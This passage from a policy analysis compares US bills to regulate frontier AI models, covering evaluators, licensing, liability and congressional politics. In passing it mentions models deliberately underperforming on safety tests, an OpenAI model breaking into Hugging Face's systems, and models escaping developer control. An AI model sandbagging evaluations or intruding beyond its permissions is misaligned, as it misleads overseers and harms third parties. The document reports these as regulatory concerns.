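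Limits on capabilities address the real concern but require a trustworthy way to measure it. A company could improve abilities that the chosen tests leave out, or make its models deliberately underperform on the tests. The requirement for human oversight may be more practical, since an evaluator inside a company can see whether people review the experiments that AI systems propose. Even then, CAISI would have to distinguish real review from an employee approving hundreds of changes a day without reading them.

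Some company leaders have also accepted the idea of limits. Hashim and colleagues noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had called for standards to keep people in control of the future. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the two had proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such an agreement would bind only the companies that joined it, and each would have a reason to leave if a competitor outside it pulled ahead.

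#### Liability and the 18-month delay

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party when OpenAI's model broke in, since it was neither testing nor using the model. Under ordinary negligence law, such a victim would usually have to prove that the developer had been careless, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence. Liability also covers dangers that government tests miss, and it would give companies a financial reason to look for them. It works less well for the worst cases, since no company could pay for a pandemic. It also seems better suited to cases where a model acts on its own than to cases where a customer deliberately uses one to commit a crime.

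Most of the draft's requirements would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues considered the draft the strongest of the three but said its biggest problem was time. The 18 months before the draft appeared covered all the events from the announcement that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI to the attack on Hugging Face.

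The sponsors had a practical reason to allow time. The July FRONTIER Act gave a new office 180 days to write three sets of rules, which it almost certainly could not have done. Hiring people who can test frontier models, getting them security clearances and writing enforceable standards would take longer still. But Congress could stagger the duties. Companies could start reporting incidents within weeks, for example, because reporting does not require government evaluators.

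If Congress enacted the bill on July 1, 2027, the delay would postpone most duties until January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before Trump's term ends. His administration would have the emergency powers and write many of the standards, but his successor would be the first to apply most of them.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a larger AI safety package, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues described the system it would create as a "full-on licensing regime". IVOs, rather than government staff, would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer could not release it until the regulator at Commerce approved it. Schiff's bill would require approval of the model itself, whereas the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 had left open whether a license would cover a company or each of its models.

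A licensing rule reverses what happens when officials do nothing. Under Romney's 2024 bill, a developer that had tested its model and notified the government could go ahead unless the government objected. Under a licensing rule, the developer has to wait for an answer, unless the law treats silence as consent. An understaffed office would have let too many models through under Romney's bill, but under a licensing rule it would delay every model in the queue, including harmless ones.

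Deadlines and appeals matter more for the same reason. A 90-day limit like the one in Romney's bill protects a developer only if missing it has consequences. Federal courts can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but they generally cannot tell it what to decide, and a lawsuit might outlast the model's commercial life. A refusal would at least give the developer a definite decision to challenge, unlike the informal request that delayed GPT-5.6.

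Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. Experts across the political spectrum had already called that practice licensing, according to the Center for American Progress. A statute could replace private requests with published criteria and formal decisions. It would also extend the requirement to companies that have so far been able to release models without asking, and they might see it as an entirely new burden.

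In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. He was glad that the biggest AI companies wanted regulation, and he called putting "truly independent monitors" inside them one of the most promising suggestions. He argued that only a law could require this of every company. Of the three bills, however, only the SAFE AI Act would place the government's own evaluators inside the companies.

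### One dangerous model under each bill

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous virus. Officials know of nobody planning an attack, and the developer wants to release the model next week.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the model would presumably fail the government's standards, and the Secretary could block its release. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval. The revised FRONTIER Act has no federal standard for the model to fail. The government could order the developer to improve its safeguards, but to stop the release under the emergency power in the July version, the Secretary would have to find that the risk was imminent. That is hard to show when the harm depends on what an unknown customer might do.

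| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | Assigned private evaluators | Government evaluators inside companies | Private evaluators |
| How Commerce could stop a model | By ordering the developer to stop | By blocking its release, or by emergency order | By withholding approval |
| Use inside the company | Covered by the July version's audits and emergency orders | Tests required before internal use | The approval rule applies to release |
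| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Republican sponsor | None | Celeste Maloy | None |
| Status on December 6 | Revision released in November, with the July version still in committee | Discussion draft released December 2, not introduced | Introduced December 3 |

### Anthropic's narrower alternative

Before the election, Anthropic had circulated a draft bill with a much narrower power to block models. Politico obtained it and reported on October 16 that company representatives had quietly shown it to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come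 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies periodically. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

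In the virus example, the risk would be of the right kind and easily large enough, but the company could argue that it was not "imminent". A model that helped someone build a chemical weapon might not qualify, since chemical weapons are not on the list. A company that pays for its own evaluation could not necessarily dictate the findings, but an evaluator that hoped to be hired again would have some reason to be lenient. Trahan's assigned evaluators are meant to solve that problem.

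Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Officials can currently try to use export law, as they did against Anthropic in June. A law that let them block models only in the listed cases could take that option away. Hashim also feared that passing a weak law would make Congress less likely to pass a strong one later.

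Anthropic replied that the bill reflected "sensible policies" it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. Its experience that month also gives some support for keeping the power narrow. The department took two of its models off the market without publishing the evidence, and a law with specific thresholds would make it harder to do that for a weak or political reason. But thresholds could restrain officials without being this restrictive. Congress could keep the requirement that a danger be imminent for emergency orders against products already in use, and drop it for reviews of models before release.

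### Other objections

Republicans have objected to several features that the three bills share. In March the White House asked Congress not to create a new body to write AI rules. When Cruz blocked Warner's bill in September, he wanted independent judges and a solution to the patchwork of state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the White House's request, because it would give new powers to an existing body, CAISI. But the White House was objecting to new regulation as much as to new offices, so the bill may not persuade anyone who supported the request.

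Maloy made a Republican case for a federal floor. In the announcement from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said companies should show that they had "done their homework" before their most powerful systems went into wide use, and that the bill let Utah and other states adopt their own safeguards. Republicans have often defended states' powers on other subjects, and Hawley and several Republican governors had opposed preemption on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has also argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast, according to Hashim and colleagues. His argument is not an endorsement of any of the three bills, but it suggests that some other Republicans may join Maloy.

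Many safety advocates want binding rules and wide coverage. The SAFE AI Act would meet all three demands in the letter ARI published in September, including examining models before internal use, though most of the Act would take effect late. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the demand for binding government standards, because its orders apply to particular companies.

The hardest practical question for the SAFE AI Act is whether the government could staff it. If Commerce placed ten evaluators at each of six companies, at $250,000 a year per evaluator, they would cost $15 million a year before spending on computing power or standards. That is about as much as CAISI's total funding for 2026, by Transformer's estimate. It is a small sum for the federal government, but Congress would have to appropriate it every year. Using private evaluators would reduce the department's workload, and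 the White House accord, under which six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, may help a market for such evaluators develop early.

Democrats who criticized the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic would be giving the same department, under the same president, a stronger legal basis for blocking models. The MONITOR Act carries the greatest risk of favoritism, because every covered release would need the department's approval. The risk is smaller with emergency orders, which officials would have to justify one at a time. Still, the June order showed that officials could act without a statute, and one that required clear criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court would restrain them more than the current arrangement does.

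### The select committee and the weeks left in the session

Senators also disagreed about whether to create a select committee on AI. Congress uses select committees for subjects that cut across its permanent committees. They can hold hearings and develop expertise, but most cannot send bills to the floor unless the chamber gives them that power. Without that power, a select committee on AI would have to hand its conclusions to the same committees that have failed to agree since 2023.

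The dispute involved senators from several of the committees that deal with AI. Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Hickenlooper is a member. Chris Van Hollen is the senior Democrat on the appropriations subcommittee that funds NIST, and Ron Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee. A select committee could bring such members together, but it would also take attention, and perhaps authority, from chairs who have waited years to write these laws.

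Maria Cantwell has the most to lose in that respect. She is the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and is in line to become its chair in January. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) set out her six principles in October for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. If the new Senate wants a bill quickly, her committee could begin work on one while a select committee was still hiring staff. But members of the Judiciary and Intelligence Committees would expect a say in a bill with rules on liability or classified testing.

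The current Congress had four weeks left on December 6. None of the three bills had been through a markup, which made them poor candidates for attachment to the annual defense bill or a year-end spending bill. H.R. 9363, the narrower bill to codify CAISI, was a better candidate because the House Science Committee had approved it unanimously in June and it would impose nothing on companies. As of December 6, no proposal to codify CAISI had become law through either kind of year-end bill.

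Attaching the June text unchanged could also complicate the plans for 2027, because the text bans regulating a company with information it gave CAISI. The SAFE AI Act would make CAISI a regulator that depends on such information, so its sponsors would first have to repeal the ban or write an exception to it.
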